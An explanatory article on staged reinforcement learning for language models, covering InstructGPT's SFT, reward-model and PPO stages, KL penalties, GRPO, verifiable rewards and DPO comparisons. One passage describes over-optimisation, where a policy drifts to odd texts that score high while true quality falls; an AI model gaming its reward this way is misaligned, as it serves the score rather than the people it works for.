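# Staged reinforcement learning: from a pre-trained policy to a reward model to a fine-tuned policy

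## The stages, and one language-model pipeline from start to finish

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward that scores what it did, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system chooses its actions using a *policy*, a function that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the policy is the language model itself.

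For tasks like summarising an article, developers train a policy in stages. They first train it by prediction or imitation, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to score the policy's outputs roughly as people would, and then use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards outputs with high scores. The later stages usually begin from weights saved from an earlier stage, called the *starting checkpoint*. In the textbook version of reinforcement learning, someone writes the reward as a rule, such as the score in a video game, and the policy begins with random weights. Neither works well for summarising, because nobody has a formula for a good summary and a network with random weights produces only noise for people to judge.

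InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is a good example because OpenAI reported the size and make-up of the data, the starting points and the main settings for each stage. Developers have since changed several parts of the pipeline, but much of the later work is easiest to understand as a modification of it.

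### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI began with GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). GPT-3 is a *pre-trained model*: it had learned to predict text from a broad sample of the internet, before any training on a reward. Such a model, call it p, gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

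p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Pre-training adjusts the weights to make real text probable, which means minimising the next-token loss:

loss = − Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true or useful.

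A pre-trained model is already a policy of sorts, because given a prompt x, it defines a probability p(y | x) for every possible answer y. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, notes that a base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or four more questions in the style of an exam paper. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

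In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the first correction to the pre-trained model, people write demonstrations of the wanted behaviour and the model trains to imitate them. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pre-training, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Roboticists call the equivalent step behaviour cloning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to write the demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface supplied 1,430, and the contractors wrote the other 11,295 because people seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 and OpenAI needed some to get started. The prompts were a little less varied than 12,725 separate instructions would be, because OpenAI built several training examples from some of the contractors' instructions by swapping the worked examples inside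 them.

OpenAI trained the SFT models on this data for 16 passes. By the usual test they had overfitted after one pass, because their loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped improving. But people preferred the models that trained for longer, and the reward model also gave them higher scores. Even in this textbook case the stages were not strictly one-way, since OpenAI used scores from the second-stage reward model to choose the final SFT checkpoint from the first stage.

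### The reward model

In the second stage, contractors ranked outputs instead of writing demonstrations. Demonstrations are slow to write, and someone who could not write a good poem can often tell which of two poems is better. OpenAI used 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked 4 to 9 answers. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. Most answers came from the supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

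The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original layer turned the network's internal state into a probability for each token, the new one turns it into a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. To train it, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. If w is the answer a person preferred and l the one that lost, then

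P(w beats l) = σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the loss for that pair is

loss = − log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

When two answers have equal scores, people are predicted to choose each one half the time; a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's share to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

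When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in many pairs and the pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. Treating all the pairs from a prompt as one unit prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the network had to process each answer only once.

In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose rankings they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models were close to the highest accuracy their labels allowed. The reward model also reflected the standard used to rank its training data, which put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked the contractors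 to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The third stage needs prompts but no human labels. OpenAI used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

Two copies of a fine-tuned model take part. One of them, π, is the policy in training. The other stays frozen as the *reference policy*, ρ. This notation comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who had trained a smaller language model in much the same way, and so does the quantity that training tries to maximise:

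R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for making an answer more probable than the reference policy does. Averaged over the answers that π generates, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the second term is called the *KL penalty*. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Even with a β this small, the penalty can be substantial, because the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If π makes each token of a 100-token answer one and a half times as likely as ρ does, the log-ratio is about 40 and the penalty is about 0.8 points, slightly less than the one-point lead that wins 73% of comparisons.

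Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards whatever texts the reward model scores highest, including strange ones unlike anything the contractors ranked. On such texts the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to ρ, since people judged only the style.

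The algorithm that carries out the maximisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. It alternates between sampling and updating. First the current policy writes a batch of answers. For each token PPO then estimates an *advantage* A, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from one more network, the *value function* or critic, which predicts the reward still to come; measuring results against this prediction reduces the noise in the updates. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so, within a limit. Let q be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

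min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, as in InstructGPT, a good token that has already become 20% more likely earns nothing by rising further until the policy writes a new batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all, though one task that went badly wrong accounts for the negative figure.

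The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy near an earlier version of itself. The clip limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with the one that generated the latest batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with ρ, which stays fixed, so it limits how far the policy can move over the whole of training.

OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes for each model, in 500 batches of 512 answers, and each prompt appeared about eight times. The networks involved were derived as follows.

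| Network | Starting checkpoint | Further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model, the baseline for evaluation | GPT-3 of the same size | 16 passes over the demonstrations |
| Reward model (6 billion parameters) | 6-billion GPT-3, fine-tuned on public language datasets | One pass over the comparisons |
| Starting policy for reinforcement learning | GPT-3 of the same size | 2 passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pre-training text |
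| Reference policy ρ | The starting policy | None |
| Trained policy π | The starting policy | PPO, 256,000 episodes |
| Value function (6 billion parameters) | The reward model | Trains alongside π |

This pipeline is more complicated than the three-step diagram usually used to represent InstructGPT. The main text of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model. The appendix instead gives the lineage in the table, attributes it mostly to historical accident, and reports that other starting points gave similar results. OpenAI also used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes, so the largest policy trained against a reward model about a thirtieth of its size. In the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, the PPO updates also included pre-training text to limit the loss of older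 skills.

The contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The SFT models ranked between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning contributed. Most of the test prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or when the judges were contractors who had produced none of the training data.

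### Where the order came from

The method originally didn't use a pre-trained policy. Christiano and colleagues trained policies from random weights on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and was updated using the predicted reward; a person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one; and the reward model was refitted to all the choices so far. The first clips showed the untrained policy, and later clips showed what it had since learned to do. New clips came less often as training went on.

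With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned substantially on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare with, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour to give. Across these experiments, people judged under 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

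Over the next three years, researchers began starting with a policy that was already trained. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained the policy to imitate human play before anyone compared clips. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. Contractors picked the best of four continuations of a text, and 5,000 such choices were enough to shift the model's style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the original's 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then added supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries before the comparisons, the reward model and PPO. InstructGPT kept that order and widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might ask.

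### What has changed since

Many later pipelines drop the value function. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory, and its job is awkward in language tasks, where the reward model usually scores only the finished answer while the critic has to make a sensible prediction at every token along the way. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a comparison among several samples, a method they called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward, and the advantage of answer i is

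Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in the answer receives that same advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipped ratio. If the policy tries a problem four times and only one attempt earns a reward of 1, with the others earning 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group offers no direction for improvement. The KL penalty remains, but as a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

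DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence that GRPO beats PPO. GRPO's memory saving is more certain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO keeps two copies of the language model in memory, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs a third for the value function. In exchange, GRPO needs more samples per prompt.

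The larger change is that some pipelines now supplement or replace the learned reward with programmatic checks. DeepSeek's 2024 experiments still used a trained reward model, but a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses the results of such checks as the reward. *What Broke & Why* places it last in the 2026 order of stages, after pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the checks supplement the learned reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes models that go straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on programmatic checks. Its developers trained no reward model, because every prompt in their data had a clear test of correctness and noise from a learned score could have swamped the training signal.

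That reasoning applies only to tasks with a test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained first on verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then on software engineering, and kept reinforcement learning from human feedback as a separate later stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, also keeps a learned reward for open-ended quality, but it uses an existing open reward model instead of training one. The last stage is also less settled than it was. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained a set of specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to match the specialists on text it generates itself.

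Pipelines that still use a learned reward model often build it from a model in the same family as the policy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from automatic checkers for logic and code, and from a reward model for tasks without a verifiable answer. The developers fine-tuned their SFT model to make this reward model, which compares each response with a fixed reference response.

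## Why the policy comes first and the reward model second

Developers start with imitation because the later stages learn from the policy's own outputs, and a policy that almost never does anything good gives people almost nothing to compare. The mathematics of a reward model doesn't require a competent policy first. Christiano and colleagues trained the two together from random weights, and this worked on several tasks. How much the order matters depends on the task and the starting model.

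### What a weak policy costs

Suppose that every output either succeeds or fails, that the policy succeeds with probability p, and that a person compares two independent outputs for the same prompt. The person has grounds for a preference only if one output succeeded and the other failed. This can happen in two ways, so

P(the outputs differ) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, only 0.2% of pairs differ, so a person has to look at about 500 pairs to find one that does. With p = 0.3, 42% differ. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people convey a few hundred bits of information per hour through comparisons, and a single comparison carries at most one bit. At 300 comparisons an hour, a person would find 126 informative pairs an hour when judging the better policy, but only one about every 100 minutes when judging the weaker one.

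Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. If each answer succeeds with probability p, all eight answers in a group of eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Pairs that differ | Groups of eight that all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 43.0% |
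| 0.3 | 42% | 5.8% |

Raising p helps far more than using larger groups. With the 64 samples per question that DeepSeek used, about 94% of groups would still contain no successes at p = 0.001. Imitation is an efficient way to raise p, which measures the policy's *coverage*, meaning how much probability it gives to the outputs that later stages need. The returns diminish, though. Going from p = 0.3 to p = 0.5 only raises the share of informative pairs from 42% to 50%, and beyond that the share falls because more pairs are then two successes.

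The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks where some failures are better than others. One of two bad summaries is usually worse, and a simulated robot that staggers two steps before falling has done better than one that falls at once. A judge can rank such failures, and the policy can improve by learning to produce the better ones, which is probably why Christiano and colleagues could start from random weights. The calculation fits best when a near miss looks exactly like a hopeless attempt, as it does in some Atari games but not others.

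### Atari with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues took the method of Christiano and colleagues and added human demonstrations, because random exploration produced too narrow a range of behaviour for judges to say much about. Their protocol has eight steps:

1. An expert plays the game and supplies demonstrations.
2. The policy pre-trains by imitating them.
3. The policy plays, and the researchers draw random pairs of clips from its games, each clip 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long.
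4. An annotator picks the better clip in each pair, calls them equal, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the pair goes in the bin.
5. Optionally, a program pairs each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better. Every pair that the annotator judged yields two more labels this way, at no human cost.
6. The reward model trains on all the labels.
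7. The policy pre-trains on the demonstrations a second time, now with rewards from the reward model.
8. The policy plays and learns from the predicted reward, the annotator labels new clips, the reward model trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

The policy pre-trains twice because of a circular dependency. It is a network that estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that will follow, and it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its loss has three terms:

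J = J_Q + λ₂ · J_E + λ₃ · J_L2

The imitation term, J_E, pushes the value estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for other actions by a set margin. J_Q makes each estimate consistent with the reward that follows, and J_L2 keeps the weights small. The imitation term needs no rewards, so the policy can train on it before a reward model exists, which gives the annotator behavior worth comparing. J_Q needs a reward for every step of the demonstrations, so the policy can train on the full loss only after the first labels have produced a reward model.

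The researchers tested this on nine games, including Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which they chose because a player must explore a great deal before scoring. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 of them before reinforcement learning began, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs, a program replaced the annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score, but the agent never received that score. The researchers ran each set-up three times and trained each agent for 50 million steps.

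Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 labels. On Hero, extra labels helped only agents that also had demonstrations. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with the full 6,800 and no demonstrations. A program generated these labels from the true score, so careless judging cannot explain the failures. It is more likely that the clips contained nothing to prefer. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player scores only after a long series of correct moves, so nearly every pair of early clips is a tie at zero. The reward model can learn from these ties that two failures deserve equal scores, but not what success looks like.

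A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was often enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On a scale from random play to the best result for each game, the agent with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons scored higher on its worst game than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations scored on their median game.

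In some runs, human contractors replaced the program that labelled clips. They preferred clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring, apparently to guide a weak policy in a promising direction without demonstrations, but the resulting reward models trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that made no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, human labels failed where the program's labels succeeded, partly because people marked the agent down for dying, which does not lower the score.

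In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro, a driving game, they made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to an expert who played rather poorly. Enduro was the only game where every trained agent, with or without demonstrations, outplayed people. The imitation term remains in the loss during reinforcement learning and the demonstrations stay in the agent's memory, so a weak expert can keep making the policy worse. However, phasing the term out brought no significant improvement. Automatic labels, which always favor the expert, carry a similar risk. They lowered the score in Breakout because the demonstrators did not use the strongest tactic, tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

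The Atari results also show why developers don't stop after imitation. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores on Pong and Enduro, which perfect imitation of a human player could not do. In Private Eye, the clearest exception, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation alone unless the researchers also used automatic labels from the demonstrations.

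### Language models that skip the imitation stage

Pre-training on an enormous range of text gives a language model coverage before anyone writes a demonstration for it. Several recent studies tested whether such a model still needs SFT before reinforcement learning by training the same model with and without SFT. None of the four below trains a reward model on human comparisons, so they test only whether imitation should come before reinforcement learning. Their starting models also differ in how much post-training they have already had, and "without SFT" usually means without SFT on the task being studied.

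The starkest failure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to avoid using more powerful tools than a job needs. Each agent had six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. The narrow tools returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second. The reward was +1 for finishing the job with narrow tools and −1 for calling a broad tool too early. When the researchers applied GRPO with groups of eight directly to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 example trajectories, the same model's reward rose steadily to near its maximum. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably produce valid tool calls without SFT. The model already reasoned at length before answering, so general ability does not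 guarantee that a model can reliably produce a particular output format.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that SFT before reinforcement learning helped one model but not another on the same task. The models turned written descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams, and the reward combined automatic measures of a diagram's syntax, readability and faithfulness to a reference diagram. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.926 out of 1 on syntax with SFT first and 0.664 without it. The researchers' explanation matches the calculation for groups: when all four candidates in a group are poor, ranking them against each other gives only noise. For Qwen 2.5 14B, SFT made no significant difference to syntax or readability, and faithfulness was higher without it (0.601 against 0.567).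 The researchers think Qwen could already handle the output format, and that SFT tied it to the patterns in the training diagrams.

The researchers call SFT indispensable for Llama, but their other runs suggest this is too strong. As a check, they coded the same reward in two separate ways. With the second version, Llama without SFT scored 0.839 on syntax, up from 0.664 with the first, but only 39 of its 105 diagrams were valid, down from 88. With a reward that favoured faithfulness, Llama without SFT scored 0.867 and produced 93 valid diagrams, while Llama with SFT scored 0.801 and produced 38. The quality scores cover only valid diagrams, so some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Still, these varied results suggest that SFT made a good outcome more likely for Llama under the main reward, and that reinforcement learning without it sometimes worked.

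*Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics in three rounds. In each round, the model attempted problems, a larger model marked the answers and wrote new problems based on the failures, and the smaller model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) began at 9.64%. After three rounds, it reached 11.98% without prior supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with 28.02% when the model first had SFT on 1,500 hard problems.

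A shortage of informative pairs cannot fully explain this gap. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the procedure used a reference solution as the winner, so there was always a pair to train on. Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT supplied basic patterns of reasoning for later rounds to build on. Oddly, most of the difference appeared in the last round. After two rounds, the scores were 11.15% without SFT and 14.48% with it. The exam also had only 30 problems, so while it is reasonable to conclude that SFT helped, I would not rely on the size of the effect.

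A customer-support study published in November 2026 points the other way. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about a company's referral programme. The reward favoured answers that the agent's retrieved evidence supported and that covered the verified parts of what a human operator had said. The team compared several agents on 500 past conversations:

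| Agent | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Conversations given a text answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-the-shelf model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| SFT only | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| GRPO from the off-the-shelf model | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The agent that skipped SFT hallucinated slightly less and answered far more often than the agent that had both stages, but it addressed the customer's need slightly less often. The choice of reward affected hallucinations much more. Another GRPO agent, whose reward favoured the operators' style, hallucinated in 23.5% of its answers. SFT on filtered examples from a stronger model had made the agent less likely to give a text answer, and some of that effect may have persisted through the reinforcement learning. In a live trial, the agent trained directly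 with GRPO closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2% for the SFT agent, and reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations, compared with 3.1%. The trial did not include the agent that had both stages.

The off-the-shelf model in this study could already call tools and hold a support conversation, so it had plenty of coverage. Its main fault was making unsupported claims, which a reward could penalise directly. The 4-billion-parameter tool user, by contrast, lacked coverage. The studies support SFT as a remedy for missing coverage but give little reason to make it compulsory. Rombach and colleagues recommend a small pilot before committing to it. One such pilot would sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts and count how many groups contain both good and bad answers. If most do, reinforcement learning has differences in reward to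 learn from.

### Why train a reward model at all

Once people have compared the policy's outputs, training a reward model on those comparisons and using it to fine-tune the policy usually gives better results than fine-tuning the policy on the comparisons directly. The reason is not obvious. The comparisons already record which answers people prefer, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses them to make those answers more probable than the rejected ones, without a separate reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that a reward model computed from a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and will usually contain less. Sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about people's preferences either.

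The paper's first result is that, under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model makes no difference. The argument begins by treating a policy as a reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its score:

r_π(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a prediction of people's choices, which a developer can fit to the comparisons directly:

P(w beats l) = σ( log π(w | x) − log π(l | x) )

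The two-stage method instead fits a separate reward r and then looks for the policy that earns the most reward, with a bonus for spreading its probability over many answers. That policy has a known form:

π\*(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(r) over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

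log π\*(w | x) − log π\*(l | x) = r(x, w) − r(x, l)

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with scores 2, 1 and 0. The best policy gives them probabilities of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The log of 66.5/24.5 is 1, which is the gap between the first two scores, so the policy and the reward model both predict that people will choose the first answer over the second 73% of the time. The policy therefore fits the comparisons as well as the reward model it came from. If the two networks can represent the same set of scoring functions, and training finds the true optimum each time, both routes lead to the same policies, however well the comparisons cover the possible answers. If there is also a KL penalty towards a reference policy, and the policy network can represent the best solutions, the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO.

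In practice the results differ. The researchers used Pythia, a family of small open language models, on the Reddit summarisation task from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with GPT-4o judging each summary against one written by a person. They fine-tuned one model with ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. For the second model, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same SFT checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. They then trained the second model on these pairs with the same DPO loss, settings and number of updates.

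For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the SFT policy won 26.2% of comparisons, DPO on the human pairs won 49.7%, and DPO on the reward model's pairs won 56.1%. A second pass over the human pairs raised the 49.7% only to 52.2%, while using that second pass to train on the reward model's pairs raised it to 59.3%. This gain required no new human judgments, so the reward model had captured information in the comparisons that direct training missed. At 2.8 billion parameters, one pass of DPO won 54.9% with the human pairs and 60.8% with the reward model's pairs.

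The paper considers five explanations and rejects each as the main cause:

- Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves.
- Direct training fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference policy.
- Training on fresh samples is an easier optimisation problem.
- A reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.
- A reward model generalises better to unfamiliar outputs.

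The gap persisted when the researchers changed the source of the samples, the source of the labels and the size of the models. Reward models generalised better than policies used as scorers, but they also predicted held-out preferences better on familiar data, which suggests that the scoring function was easier to learn. The researchers acknowledge that these factors are hard to rule out conclusively and claim only that they do not fully explain the gap.

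Its own explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. If people's preferences about summaries follow a fairly simple rule, a network may need fewer comparisons to learn the rule than to learn to write summaries that satisfy it. The reward model and the policy have practically the same architecture and can represent equally many functions, so this explanation also relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is much larger than the function requires.

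On this account, the first stage finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. The two stages therefore search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the network can represent. Training the policy directly means searching the larger set with the same limited data. Using a reward model assumes that a simple rule lies behind people's choices, which helps when the assumption is roughly true. The paper proves that direct training would give the same result if one could restrict it to the smaller set, but the only convenient way known to do that is to train a reward model first.

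Several experiments support this. When reward models were used to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size. A larger reward model brought no clear improvement, but a larger policy did help. Similarly, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was enough to improve a 175-billion-parameter policy.

The researchers also looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, writing is hardly more complicated than judging, and the gain from the reward model shrank to about one percentage point (23.2% against 21.9%). They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the hidden reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so judging is as hard as writing. The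 reward model brought no gain on this task (0.352 against 0.354), while a second pass of direct training brought a slight one (0.358).

The ROUGE-L test is limited evidence because a reward model without access to the reference will predict ROUGE-L poorly, and a poor reward model would fail to help under almost any theory of why good ones do. The two-word test is cleaner, although GPT-4o supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts. The evidence also comes mostly from small models on one kind of task, and the paper presents its explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. If the explanation is right, the advantage of training a reward model first should grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, software tool use and robot control, which others can test.

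## Turning a policy into a reward model

A network has to represent a text well before it can score it well, and a trained language model already represents text well. Developers therefore usually build a reward model for text by copying a language model, replacing its last layer and training the result on comparisons, rather than starting from random weights. Ziegler and colleagues published the first full account of this conversion, and most later pipelines follow it with small changes.

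### The conversion, step by step

Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from a copy of ρ, the frozen model that was also the policy's starting point. For the summarising tasks, ρ was GPT-2. For the two tasks on writing style, ρ was GPT-2 trained further on books, so the reward model began with weights already adapted to the kind of prose it would score.

The next step is to swap the output layer for one that gives a single score. Inside GPT-2, each token becomes a list of 1,280 numbers, and each layer updates the lists using the tokens that came before. The new output layer turns the last list into the score:

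r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the final list of 1,280 numbers at the last position of the answer, and w is a list of 1,280 weights. The score is computed from the last position because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only that position can reflect the whole answer. The weights in w start out random, so the first scores are meaningless even though h already contains much information about the text. The new layer makes up less than two millionths of the network's parameters.

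The reward model then trains on the labellers' picks from sets of four answers, a format that spreads the cost of reading each prompt. If they picked answer b, the loss is

loss = − log [ exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ]

With two answers instead of four, this loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score assigns the chosen one a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, the probability is 61% and the loss is 0.49.

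The labels were noisy. Two labellers picked the same answer 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% by chance. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass over the labels to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data. One pass became the custom, but it isn't always best. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for one, two or three passes. The best model for eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and data had trained for two passes.

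For the style tasks, policies were about equally good whether the reward model was trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels. Ziegler and colleagues point to an earlier finding that a network trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If h already separates cheerful prose from gloomy prose, the network mostly has to learn from the labels which direction to reward. Summaries needed more labels, and an automatic measure of their quality was still improving at 60,000.

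The last step is to normalise the scores. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled each reward model so that its scores for ρ's own answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of 7 would become 2. This keeps the answers in the same order, but the scale matters in reinforcement learning because the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. Without a fixed scale, the same β could let the policy move further from ρ with one reward model than with another.

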